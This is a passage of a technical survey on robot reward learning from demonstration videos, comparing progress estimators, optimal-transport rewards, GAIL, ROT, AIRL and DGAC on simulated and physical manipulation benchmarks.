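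The version published in 2025 reports tests of PROGRESSOR on six simulated robot manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, with 100 expert videos per task and no reward from the environment. PROGRESSOR beat Rank2Reward and the other baselines on most of the tasks, and did so within a tenth of the allotted training on opening a drawer and hammering. Push-back helped most on harder tasks such as opening a door. On the easiest task, reaching for a point, performance peaked early and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back kept penalising the agent after it had learned to behave like the expert. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar progress reward, but pushes its estimates for the agent's frames towards zero and makes them highly uncertain.

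### TimeRewarder: training on reversed pairs

All of these networks learn from videos of success, in which almost nothing goes wrong. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gets examples of failure from the same videos by reversing the order of frames. Its network takes two frames and predicts the time between them as a fraction of the video's length. In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 50 counts as +0.3, and going from 50 to 20 counts as −0.3. Training favours pairs that are close together, because the reward for each of the robot's steps is the predicted time between one frame and the next.

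TimeRewarder beat the other learned rewards, including VIP, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR, on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 videos per task. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object. In another test, the agent made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP's and Rank2Reward's scores rose anyway, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the agent moved the window.

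These results depended on an extra signal that marked when the agent had succeeded. Without it, no agent completed a task within the 200,000 training steps, although those trained with TimeRewarder completed parts of the tasks. PROGRESSOR's tests used no such signal but allowed 1.5 million steps.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the loss in VIP's published code has no minimum, so the network can keep lowering it by making all the distances larger. In practice, training often reached roughly the right distances multiplied by a constant, but nothing guaranteed this.

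### When later does not mean better

All five methods assume that a later frame in a successful video shows a better situation. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behaviour always makes progress towards the goal.

The table-clearing robot example shows what this leaves out. Suppose the encoder works perfectly, so the distance between embeddings equals the object's distance from the bin. The distances are 2, 1 and 0 along the straight route past the espresso machine, and 3, 2, 1 and 0 along the detour.

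| Reward | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, with penalty | −7 | −6 |
| Reduction in distance, as in VIP | 3 | 3 |
| Negative squared distance, as in XIRL (before scaling) | −5 | −14 |

VIP's reward gives both routes the same total, though with discounting it would slightly favour the straight route, which brings the reward sooner. XIRL's reward clearly favours the straight route, because every extra step spent away from the goal lowers the total. On the straight route, the robot looks closer to the goal at each step, even while it crosses the forbidden area.

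Demonstrations that all take the detour may not solve this. They end with the same picture and include no frames of a cup beside the espresso machine, so the encoder's output for such a frame is an extrapolation. Rank2Reward's classifier and PROGRESSOR's push-back would probably lower the frame's score because it is unfamiliar, but they would do the same for a harmless new route around the other side of the table. Videos of successes alone do not show which departures from the demonstrations matter to the owner. Tian and colleagues compare RAPL with cycle-consistency on tasks of this kind.

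The assumption also causes trouble when a robot has to move back before it can move forward. If a cup is stuck behind the coffee jar, the robot may have to pull it one unit away from the bin, and a reward based on distance to the bin gives −1 for that step. A robot can learn through reinforcement learning to accept a small loss for a later gain, but an untrained robot may rarely reach the gain. Demonstrations that include the backward step can help, since the encoder may learn that a cup clear of the jar is a later stage of the task.

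That works only if the two stages look different. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and draws back. The hand is in front of the drawer twice, four steps from the end and again one step from the end. If the two images are identical, the network learns the average, 2.5 steps, which is wrong both times. They suggest giving the network several recent frames so that it can tell reaching from retreating. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and describe PROGRESSOR as unsuitable for tasks in which scenes recur.

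### Rewarding the motion of objects instead

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) argue against learning time to completion from ordinary human video, because people pause, get distracted and do two things at once. If someone stops for ten seconds while wiping a counter, every earlier frame appears ten seconds further from the goal. Such videos also rarely show failures, so a robot may earn reward for making the right movements without completing the task.

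Their alternative is to predict how objects should move next. For each task, the software collects videos with a matching label from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of first-person kitchen recordings. Existing vision models find the relevant object, such as a microwave, and track points on it. A network then learns to predict where the points will go next, given the image, their current positions and the fraction of the task time that has passed.

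When the robot makes an attempt, the software tracks points on the same kind of object and compares their actual motion with the prediction. A point scores 1 if it moves in the predicted direction, 0.5 if it is off by 60 degrees, and 0 if it moves at right angles to the prediction or opposite to it. The reward for each step combines these scores. A pause in a human video now affects only the steps where it happens, and a backward step earns reward if people usually make one at that stage. The word "preference" in the paper's title refers to the motions that people typically produce, not to human rankings of videos.

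With the first version of the reward, the robot unexpectedly kept handling the object to collect more reward, because every step earned a reward of zero or more and finishing the task ended the attempt. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every step's reward, which made finishing early worthwhile.

The experiments on a physical arm began with a policy cloned from ten demonstrations with recorded actions. Reinforcement learning then added small corrections to the policy's output over 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table gives average success rates for three training runs, with 20 test attempts each.

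| Task | Cloned policy | After training with VIP | After training with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Training on VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, it learned to skip the first corner and move its gripper straight to where the fold should end, since that looked like the goal picture. In a failed attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway, and VIP gave some reward. Motion prediction gave none because the door had not moved.

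The results are good evidence for tracking objects, but weaker evidence against temporal distance in general. Verghese and Atkeson tested only one temporal-distance method, VIP, which is a general model, whereas they trained a new motion model for each task. TimeRewarder, which also uses time, gave no credit for the missed window handle, but it had learned from 100 videos of the same simulated robot. The amount of practice also matters. In simulation, with about 20 times as many steps, VIP matched motion prediction at opening a cabinet but not a microwave.

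Motion prediction does not solve the problem of the espresso machine either. The network learns how people usually move cups in other kitchens, where there may be no obstacles. If they usually push cups straight towards a bin, the robot earns the most reward for doing the same.

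## Rewards from matching videos by optimal transport

A progress reward compares each frame with the end of the task, so it ignores much of the route the robot took. *Optimal transport* (OT) compares the robot's whole video with a whole demonstration. It assigns a reward to every frame and, once there is an encoder, doesn't require training a separate reward network.

### Matching two videos at the lowest cost

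*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains the calculation with piles of dirt and holes. Each frame of the robot's video is a pile, each frame of the demonstration is a hole, and the aim is to fill all the holes with as little carrying as possible. The dirt from one pile can be split among several holes, so the two videos can have different lengths.

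If the robot's video has T frames and the demonstration has T′, each robot frame carries a weight of 1/T and each demonstration frame has room for 1/T′. The cost c(t, t′) is the distance between the embeddings of robot frame t and demonstration frame t′. A *coupling* μ (mu) is a table with a row for each robot frame and a column for each demonstration frame, whose entries state how much weight goes from one to the other. No entry is negative, every row sums to 1/T and every column sums to 1/T′. Multiplying each entry by its cost and adding up the results gives the total cost of the coupling. The lowest possible total is the OT cost, or Wasserstein distance, and the coupling that achieves it is μ*. The reward then follows:

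reward of frame t = −(sum over t′ of c(t, t′) × μ*(t, t′))

These rewards add up to minus the OT cost, so a policy that collects more reward produces videos that are closer to the demonstration.

Suppose the encoder turns each image into a single number, the distance a cup has moved towards the bin, and the cost is the absolute difference between two numbers. The demonstration is 0, 1, 2 and the robot's video is 0, 0.5, 2. The optimal coupling pairs the frames in order, at distances of 0, 0.5 and 0. Each pair has a weight of 1/3, so the OT cost is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The rewards for the robot's three frames are 0, −0.17 and 0. The middle frame is as close to the demonstration's 0 as to its 1, but pairing it with the 0 would force the robot's first frame to pair with the 1, which would triple the cost.

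Reversing the demonstration gives 2, 1, 0, as if the robot had taken the cup out of the bin and put it back where it started. Every frame has an exact match in the original, so the OT cost is zero. The reversed video scores better than the robot's nearly correct attempt because plain OT ignores the order of frames.

### Entropy and the Sinkhorn iterations

Finding the exact coupling is slow for long videos, so most of these methods solve a slightly different problem. They subtract ε × H(μ) from the cost, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number and H(μ), the *entropy* of the coupling, is minus the sum of μ × log μ over all entries. Entropy is highest when the weight is spread evenly, so this term favours couplings that are a little blurred. In return, the solution has a simple form, which the *Sinkhorn algorithm* finds by repeated rescaling:

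1. Turn each cost into a closeness score, K(t, t′) = exp(−c(t, t′)/ε). A cost of zero gives 1, and a large cost gives almost 0.
2. Give every column a multiplier v(t′) of 1.
3. Set each row's multiplier u(t) to 1/T divided by the sum of K × v along that row. The rows of the table u × K × v now have the right sums.
4. Set each column's multiplier to 1/T′ divided by the sum of K × u down that column. The columns now have the right sums, but the rows may be slightly off.
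5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both are close enough. The final table u × K × v is the coupling.

In the cup example with ε at 0.5, each column should sum to 0.33, but after the first pass through step 3 the sums are 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32. The robot's middle frame has split most of its weight equally between the demonstration's 0 and 1, although another robot frame is already matched to the 0. Step 4 shrinks the first column and enlarges the second, which shifts the middle frame's weight towards the 1.

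If ε is too large, the blur makes the reward inaccurate. Suppose two identical videos each have two frames, with values 0 and 1. When ε is 1, about 27% of the weight goes to the wrong frame, so a perfect copy has a transport cost of 0.27. When ε is 0.1, the cost is almost zero. In *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) tested values of ε on five simulated bodies. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the trained policies' returns by 11% to 59%. Values of 0.005 and 0.1 lowered returns by less than 4%, apart from one drop of 9%, so the exact choice matters little as long as ε is small.

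### Why matching frames amounts to inverse reinforcement learning

Early IRL methods matched features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the bin and the closeness to the espresso machine, then for any given weights a policy's return depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates. A robot that matches the demonstrator's feature averages therefore earns the same return as the demonstrator whatever the weights are, so these methods don't need to identify which of the many possible rewards is correct.

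Different videos can have the same average, however. A video in which the cup stays at 1 for three frames has the same average as the demonstration 0, 1, 2, although the cup never reaches the bin. OT compares the whole distribution of frames and gives this video a cost of 2/3.

Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved in 1958 that the OT cost equals the largest gap in average reward between the two videos under any reward function that changes by at most 1 when the embedding moves by one unit. If the robot gets the cost down to 0.1, its average reward under every such function is within 0.1 of the demonstration's. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) used such functions, called Kantorovich potentials, directly as the reward, whereas Tian and colleagues use the coupling.

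The theorem also explains why the order of the images has no effect. If a reward depends only on individual images and isn't discounted, a video and its reverse have the same return. But people usually care about how a task ends, and a robot learning by practice needs to know what to do first.

GAIL belongs to the same family. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as matching the distribution of the expert's states and actions with a different measure of mismatch. Chang and colleagues point out that KL divergence, a widely used measure of mismatch, is undefined when two distributions do not overlap, and an untrained robot may share no states with an expert. The OT cost is still defined in that case, and it falls as the robot's states get closer to the expert's.

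### From recorded actions to action-free video

Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) is an early version that needs recorded actions, because its main tests match state-action pairs. The optimal coupling depends on the whole attempt, so using it would delay the robot's reward until the end. PWIL avoids this delay by immediately assigning each new frame to the nearest demonstration frames that still have room. This greedy rule can overestimate the OT cost but never underestimate it. For example, if the demonstration is 0, 1, 2 and the robot's video is 0.4, 0, 2, the rule pairs the robot's 0.4 with the demonstration's 0, so the robot's 0 has to go to 1. The total distance is 1.4, when 0.6 was possible.

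Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on six simulated bodies with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, keeping only one of every 20 steps. They compared it with DAC, a successor to GAIL. PWIL's final performance was better on four bodies, equal on one and worse on one, though DAC needed less practice on three. Humanoid, a two-legged body, learned to run from one demonstration with PWIL and scored above 7,000. Earlier work had counted a score of 5,000 as solving the task, but a body can reach that by standing. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on opening a door, using images without actions and a learned distance.

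Chang and colleagues removed the actions from the main method. They match pairs of successive states, such as "cup at 0, then at 1", and run the Sinkhorn algorithm after each attempt. Using pairs restores some of the information about order that is lost when single states are matched. The demonstration 0, 1, 2 contains the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 2), while the reversed video contains (2, 1) and (1, 0). If the cost of matching two pairs is the difference between their first states plus the difference between their second states, the OT cost of the reversed video rises from 0 with single states to 2 with pairs.

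With a single demonstration and a million steps of practice, Chang and colleagues' policies reached 95% to 105% of the expert's return on four bodies and 74% on Humanoid. An action-free version of PWIL reached 71% to 91% on three of the bodies, 14% on Humanoid and 1% on HalfCheetah. Some of this gap comes from the greedy rule. When Chang and colleagues used that rule in their own method, returns fell by 45% on HalfCheetah and by 1% to 19% elsewhere. Matching single states instead of pairs made almost no difference on four bodies but lowered returns by 34% on Walker2d, a pair of walking legs. All of these states were exact readings from the simulator, so the tests provide little evidence about matching images.

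### Temporal OT: restoring the order

*Watch and Match* (2022) applied OT to encoded observations in a method called ROT, which also copies recorded actions. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, worked from images without actions and identified two weaknesses of plain OT. It ignores the order of frames, and its reward for a frame depends on what the robot does later. In the video 0.4, 0, 2, the first frame has a transport cost of 0.6/3, because a later frame is matched to the demonstration's 0. In the video 0.4, 1, 2, the same first frame has a cost of 0.4/3. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same step always earns the same reward, so this dependence on later frames can make training unstable.

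Temporal OT makes two changes. It compares short runs of frames by averaging the cost of a pair with the costs of the next two pairs. It also adds a time window, so a robot frame can match only demonstration frames within ten steps of its own position. In the cup example, a window of one step leaves the cost of the video 0, 0.5, 2 at 0.17 but raises the cost of the reversed demonstration from 0 to 1.33.

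Fu and colleagues tested this on nine Meta-World tasks with two demonstration videos per task and a goal that moved between attempts. ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18 image network, encoded the frames for the reward, while the policy in the main tests received the simulator's readings. The table gives average success rates over the nine tasks, with five training runs each.

| Method | Success rate |
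|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, with actions | 2.5% |
| GAIL without actions | 5.2% |
| True reward, given only on success | 20.8% |
| Plain OT, discount factor 0.99 | 27.8% |
| Plain OT, discount factor 0.9 | 35.5% |
| OT with a discount factor that adapts to progress | 35.9% |
| Temporal OT, discount factor 0.9 | 61.1% |

The true reward did badly because most robots never succeeded by chance and so never received it. The discount factor also matters a great deal. In a task of carrying a ball to a hoop, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 raised plain OT's success rate from 0% to 77%, because the agent gives less weight to distant, unreliable rewards and learns the early steps first. The fair baseline for Temporal OT is therefore 35.5%, which it still beats by 26 points. Temporal OT did worse at pushing a cylinder to a target, succeeding in 8% of attempts, compared with 14% for plain OT at the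 higher discount factor.

The time window assumes that the robot and the demonstrator work at about the same pace. Fu and colleagues sped up the demonstration of the ball task by dropping frames. Success fell from 94% to 92% at double speed, 77% at triple speed and 44% at quadruple speed. Some of the loss probably comes from the missing frames, but a slow gripper that learns from a fast human hand would have to deal with both missing frames and a difference in pace.

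Recorded actions helped Temporal OT mainly early in training. On a door-opening task, a policy first cloned from demonstrations with actions reached a 55% success rate after 100,000 steps, compared with 17% for a policy trained from scratch. After a million steps, the rates were 82% and 78%.

### Is optimal transport needed at all?

All of these rewards add up distances between a robot frame and some demonstration frames. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked how much of the machinery for choosing those frames is necessary. They proposed two much simpler rules:

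- *Minimum distance* gives each robot frame minus its distance to the closest frame anywhere in the demonstration.
- *Segment matching* cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the robot's video has frames, and compares each robot frame with the closest frame in its own segment. If the demonstration is too short, the robot's remaining frames are compared with its last frame.

Neither rule needs a coupling. They behave differently even in the cup example, where the demonstration is 0, 1, 2. The table shows the average cost per frame.

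| Robot's video | Plain OT | OT with a one-step window | Minimum distance | Segment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 2 (nearly right) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2, 1, 0 (backwards) | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 (never moves) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Minimum distance gives a perfect score to a robot that never moves, since its frames always match the start of the demonstration. OT penalises that robot because every column of the coupling must sum to 1/3, so OT has to move some of the robot's weight to the demonstration's later frames, 1 and 2.

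Dong and colleagues compared the four rewards on 32 benchmarks. For 23 of them, training was *offline*, meaning that the policy learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts and never practised. In each dataset, they took the attempt with the highest return as the only demonstration, removed the true rewards, and scored the other attempts by their distance from the demonstration. The recorded attempts include actions, which the policy needs for offline training, but the rewards came from states alone. The other nine benchmarks were Fu and colleagues' Meta-World tasks, with *online* practice and two demonstrations.

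In the offline rows, 100 points per dataset corresponds to expert performance. IQL and ReBRAC are two offline learning algorithms.

| Test | True reward | Plain OT | Temporal OT | Segment matching | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping, IQL (total of 9) | 709 | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 |
| Robot hand, IQL (total of 8) | 148 | 137 | 140 | 134 | 129 |
| Mazes, IQL (total of 6) | 390 | 385 | 383 | 384 | 404 |
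| Running and hopping, ReBRAC (total of 9) | 796 | 752 | 759 | 759 | 758 |
| Meta-World, online (average success) | 21% | 44% | 50% | 46% | 0% |

The case for OT in offline RL looks weak. Minimum distance beat plain OT in the mazes and in both sets of running tasks, and with ReBRAC all four rewards were within 1% of each other. The simpler rules are also faster. With 20 demonstrations, OT took 48 minutes to score one maze dataset and Temporal OT took 58, while training the policy took 20 minutes.

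The near-tie with ReBRAC needs some caution, because Dong and colleagues tuned the algorithm separately for each reward and dataset and reported the best result. Someone without the true reward could not choose settings this way. With the default settings, minimum distance scored 748, plain OT 729 and segment matching only 680, mainly because segment matching collapsed on one dataset. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, the two rewards that ignore order got worse, while Temporal OT and segment matching held up.

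When the robot learned online, minimum distance failed on every task. Dong and colleagues conclude that time order is essential when a robot learns by practice, since without it the robot can earn reward for resembling the wrong stage of the task. Their results support a narrower claim, because plain OT also ignores order and still succeeded in 44% of attempts. Minimum distance more likely failed because it doesn't require the robot to reach the later stages of the demonstration, whereas the column constraints of a coupling do.

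Adding order to plain OT gained a further six points, much less than the 26 that Fu and colleagues had found. The two experiments differed in several ways, including that Dong and colleagues used policies that worked from images and had to record new demonstrations for most tasks. Some of those demonstrations were poor. Segment matching beat plain OT on all nine tasks, but usually by a point or two. With its rewards smoothed over time, it averaged 49%, practically level with Temporal OT.

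A robot that works at the demonstrator's pace can therefore often do without OT, because a fixed timetable does the same job. OT has a clearer advantage when the pace differs. Suppose the robot does everything right but at half speed, so that its video is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. Plain OT gives this video a cost of zero. Segment matching compares the first three frames with 0, 1 and 2 and the rest with 2, for an average cost of 0.5. Meta-World attempts all have the same fixed length, so the benchmark provided little test of this advantage. OT still penalises some differences in timing. If the robot waits at the start and its video is 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, the OT cost is 0.4, because too much of the weight is at 0.

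### The reward depends on the embedding

The choice of distance can matter more than the choice among these rules. In their main tests, Dong and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. When they repeated the running and hopping tests with Euclidean distance, plain OT rose from 662 to 698 and became the best of the four, while Temporal OT fell from 695 to 660 and became the worst. They suggest studying how to learn a suitable representation next.

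With images, the distance depends on the encoder. Fu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 gave worse policies than ResNet-50, and that a still larger network gave no further benefit. Even with ResNet-50, some robots moved their arms just as the expert did but accomplished nothing. In one task, the robot had to put a brown block into a hole, but the block was almost the same colour as the table, and the robot moved its empty gripper to the hole. Other robots missed a door handle or failed to pick up a stick. In each case, most of the image matched the demonstration, but not the small part that mattered for the task.

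The same thing can happen with the espresso machine. Suppose the demonstration takes the detour, and its four frames are at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the bin. The robot's cup passes through the same distances but is right beside the machine in the two middle frames. If the embedding holds only the distance to the bin, the OT cost is zero. If it also holds a second number, 1 beside the machine and 0 elsewhere, and the cost adds the differences in both numbers, each middle frame loses 0.25 in reward. No coupling, time window or timetable can recover that penalty if the embedding leaves the machine out, which is why Tian and colleagues use RAPL's human rankings to train the encoder.

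## What recorded actions add: ROT and adversarial imitation

Recorded actions provide another way to train an encoder. They also let a robot start by copying the demonstrator instead of moving randomly, which can greatly reduce the practice it needs with a learned reward.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning trains the policy network to minimise

loss = average of (demonstrated action − policy's action)²

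Cloning takes no reward and no practice, but errors can compound when the robot acts on its own. A slightly wrong command moves the gripper somewhere the demonstrator never went. The policy has no examples from there, so its next command will probably be worse. If the policy has a 2% chance at each step of straying too far to recover, it will do so in about 64% of 50-step attempts. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to work only with large amounts of data because of these compounding errors.

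Cloning also copies bad actions as faithfully as good ones. Dong and colleagues used it as a baseline in their offline tests, where 100 points means expert performance. On one set of hopping recordings, cloning scored 30, while an algorithm trained with an OT reward scored 66. On a set of running recordings, they scored 42 and 43. A reward helps most when the recordings contain some behaviour that is much better than the rest.

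### GAIL: a classifier's output as the reward

Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses the recorded actions to build a reward instead of copying them directly:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train a classifier D to output a number near 1 for the learner's pairs and near 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. Give the policy a reward of −log D for each of its pairs, and improve it with reinforcement learning.
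4. Repeat until the classifier can only guess.

A pair that the classifier scores at 0.9 earns a reward of 0.11, and one that it scores at 0.1 earns 2.30. A robot that drifts away from the demonstrated path therefore earns little until it returns. Reinforcement learning takes into account the higher rewards that follow its return, so the robot can learn to correct its own errors, which cloning does not teach.

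Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a humanoid body, it matched the expert for every number of demonstrations tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL only on a task in which an arm reaches for a point. GAIL's main drawback is the amount of practice it needs, which was about as many steps as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

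### ROT: cloning first, then an OT reward

GAIL's reward changes whenever its classifier retrains, so the policy never has a fixed objective. *Watch and Match*, by Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, introduced Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), which replaces the classifier with an optimal-transport reward and uses behavior cloning to speed up early training.

In the first phase, an encoder and a policy train together to predict the demonstrator's actions from images. In the second, the robot practises, and an OT comparison with the demonstration scores each attempt. The reinforcement learning algorithm relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic starts untrained, and its poor early estimates can quickly ruin the cloned policy. ROT prevents this by keeping the cloning loss in the policy's objective:

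objective = (1 − λ) × critic's estimate − 0.03 × λ × cloning loss

The weight λ (lambda) is the share of practice observations for which the critic rates the cloned policy's action above the current policy's. If the critic rates the cloned action higher for 192 of 256 observations, λ is 0.75. As the current policy improves on the clone, λ falls and the OT reward becomes the main influence on training.

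Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated image-based tasks, with 1, 10 or 50 demonstrations depending on the benchmark. On average, it reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster than the strongest competing method on each task. Much of that average comes from two tasks. ROT learned to close a drawer 50 times faster and to spin an object with a finger 35 times faster. The median speedup was about 3.7 times. On a block-pushing task, ROT took almost twice as long as a competing adversarial method.

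ROT was tested on a physical arm in 14 tasks, such as hanging up a mug, stacking cups and pouring almonds. Each task had one demonstration, recorded with a joystick, and one hour of practice, or about 6,000 steps. Over 20 starting positions per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1% of attempts and cloning alone in 36.1%. An adversarial method with the same cloning phase and adaptive weight succeeded in 14.6%, which Haldar and colleagues attribute to slow early learning. The goals stayed in one place, so these results show that ROT can recover from new starting positions, but not that it can adapt when a hook or cup has moved. ROT did much worse at pressing a switch and at the hardest version of putting a peg in a box. The camera images barely showed whether the button was down, or whether the peg was in the box or behind it.

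Without recorded actions, ROT would lose four things:

- the starting policy;
- the encoder's initial training;
- the cloning loss during practice;
- the adaptive weight, which needs a cloned policy for comparison.

Without recorded actions, ROT would keep the OT calculation and the reinforcement learning, which need only the demonstration's images, but lose the cloned starting policy and the cloning loss. Haldar and colleagues tested each of these parts without the other. Starting from a cloned policy without keeping the cloning loss made little difference compared with OT alone. Keeping the loss without the cloned start helped somewhat, but fast learning required both.

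Recorded actions affect the OT reward through the encoder, even though the reward itself contains no actions. ROT computes the reward with a separate copy of the encoder, which it updates every 20,000 steps in the published settings. The physical arm practised for only about 6,000 steps, so with that setting its reward would have depended throughout on an encoder trained to predict actions.

### Inferring the actions, or leaving them out

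BCO, a baseline in the T-REX tests, infers the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the agent first moves at random and records its own actions to train this model. The agent can optionally run the cloned policy, retrain the model on the new data and clone again.

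The random phase took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole, 5,000 for a reaching arm and 500,000 for a four-legged body. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps to perform equally well. The model describes only the agent's own body, so the agent can reuse it for new tasks. With ten demonstrations or fewer, the results were better than GAIL's on the reaching arm and almost as good on the four-legged body. At driving a car up a hill, the results were worse than those of the methods with recorded actions.

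A model trained on a gripper's movements can infer the gripper's commands, but the movement of five human fingers may not match any command the gripper has. Random movement may also never produce the situations in the demonstration. For example, an arm moving at random will rarely pick up a cup, so its model will have few examples of how the scene changes when the arm lifts one.

The same team's *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO, 2018) avoids inferring actions. It replaces each action in GAIL with the next state, so the classifier can tell two actions apart only if their visible effects differ. Torabi and colleagues report that GAIfO performs about as well as imitation methods that are given the actions, whether it learns from simulator readings or raw images.

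Results were much poorer in the later Temporal OT experiments on robot manipulation. GAIL without actions rarely succeeded, but behavior cloning with actions did even worse, so the missing actions cannot fully explain GAIL's failures. Both methods had two demonstrations, which were probably too few when the goal moved between attempts.

### AIRL: rewards that absorb the demonstrator's surroundings

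Including actions in a reward can make it less useful in a different environment. Suppose a robot in a kitchen gets a shaping bonus equal to the reduction in a cup's distance from the bin. Pushing the cup forward from two units away to one earns 1. A reward network that takes the state and action as inputs can learn that pushing forward from two units away earns 1. If someone then puts a heavy tray in the way, the cup stays where it is and the bonus should be 0. The learned reward still gives 1 for every push, because it depends on the *dynamics* of the original kitchen, meaning how objects there respond to actions.

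Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the true reward depends only on the state. They proved that if a learned reward also depends only on the state, and produces optimal behaviour in the training environment, it still produces optimal behaviour when the dynamics change. The proof assumes a mild condition on how the states connect. They also proved that no other kind of reward guarantees optimal behaviour under every change of dynamics.

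Their method, AIRL, builds this into GAIL's classifier by giving it a score with two parts:

score = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

In AIRL, the function h accounts for the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. GAIL produces no reusable reward, because its classifier ends up giving 0.5 to every state-action pair. AIRL's classifier compares the score with the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, so training still requires the demonstrator's actions, though the finished reward does not.

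In one test, an agent learned a reward in a maze where it had to go left around a wall, and then trained on that reward in a maze where it had to go right. Only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led it to the goal. With rewards that included actions, the agent kept taking the blocked path. In another test, Fu, Luo and Levine disabled two legs of a four-legged body. Training on AIRL's state-only reward produced a new crawling gait and a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. A policy copied with GAIL scored −59 and failed to move forward.

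Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that included actions, although the gap was small on two other bodies.

Rewards learned from video cannot encode actions, but they can still encode the environment's dynamics. In a deterministic environment, AIRL's h approaches the total future reward available from each state. VIP's estimate of the number of steps left is similar, and depends on how quickly the demonstrator could work. If a new obstacle makes the route to the bin longer, the estimate becomes wrong even though the owner still wants the same result.

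### DGAC: wrist movements from human video

A more recent paper, *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), represents an action as the position and orientation of the wrist, plus one number for how far the hand is closed. This description fits both people and robots, since a gripper can follow it without human-like fingers. Where a dataset does not include the wrist's pose, software estimates it from the video.

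The method trains three models on about a million samples of human video: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts the result of an action, and a value model that estimates how close a scene is to success. The robot then gathers about 400 practice episodes by itself in three hours to adapt the dynamics and value models to its body. Each task also requires 25 demonstrations by a person who controls the robot remotely, with the actions recorded.

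The robot then makes two rounds of 20 attempts per task, while people reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure. Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC) turns the failures into training data. For a moment in a failed attempt, it finds a similar moment in a successful one and generates actions that blend what the policy would do in each. The dynamics model predicts where each action would lead, and the value model picks the best. The policy then trains on that action instead of the one from the failed attempt.

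The average success rate rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on two physical robots. The policy that scored 40% had already trained on the human videos and the 25 demonstrations, so the increase measures the benefit of practice and correction, not of the wrist data. Chen and colleagues tested the other parts of the method on five of the tasks, where the full method succeeded 85% of the time. The success rate was 63% when they trained on the same attempts without corrections, 52% when they left out the human video, and 61% when they replaced the video with an equal amount of robot data.

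Chen and colleagues also tested the value model's rankings directly by returning the robot to 30 failed states and trying the highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked corrections. The robot recovered in 63%, 33% and 3% of cases, respectively. The checks were less reliable when a failure had made the task impossible to complete, and 18% of the frames from such failures still became training examples.

### Practice time, new bodies and the encoder

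The clearest benefit of recorded actions is that the robot needs less practice. In Temporal OT's door-opening test, starting with a policy cloned from recorded actions gave a large early lead that had almost disappeared after a million steps. A simulator can run a million steps quickly, but a physical arm working at ROT's pace of 6,000 steps an hour would need about a week of continuous practice.

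The saving is hard to transfer to another robot. ROT's joystick commands work for only one arm, so a different arm would need a new demonstration for the cloning phase. The old video could still supply the OT reward if the encoder ignored the arm's appearance. DGAC's wrist format transfers better, but each new task still needs 25 demonstrations on the robot itself.

It is less clear whether recorded actions are useful for training an encoder. Behavior cloning trains the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the next action. If the espresso machine is in the same place in every demonstration, the arm's position may be enough to predict the detour around it, so the embedding can omit the machine.

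Tian and colleagues object to encoders trained by behavior cloning mainly because the action labels may be hard to obtain. Their X-MAGICAL tests compare RAPL with direct reward prediction and cycle-consistency, but not with an encoder trained on actions. No published study appears to have directly tested whether encoders trained on actions or on rankings work better under the same reward.

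## RAPL: human rankings decide which visual features count

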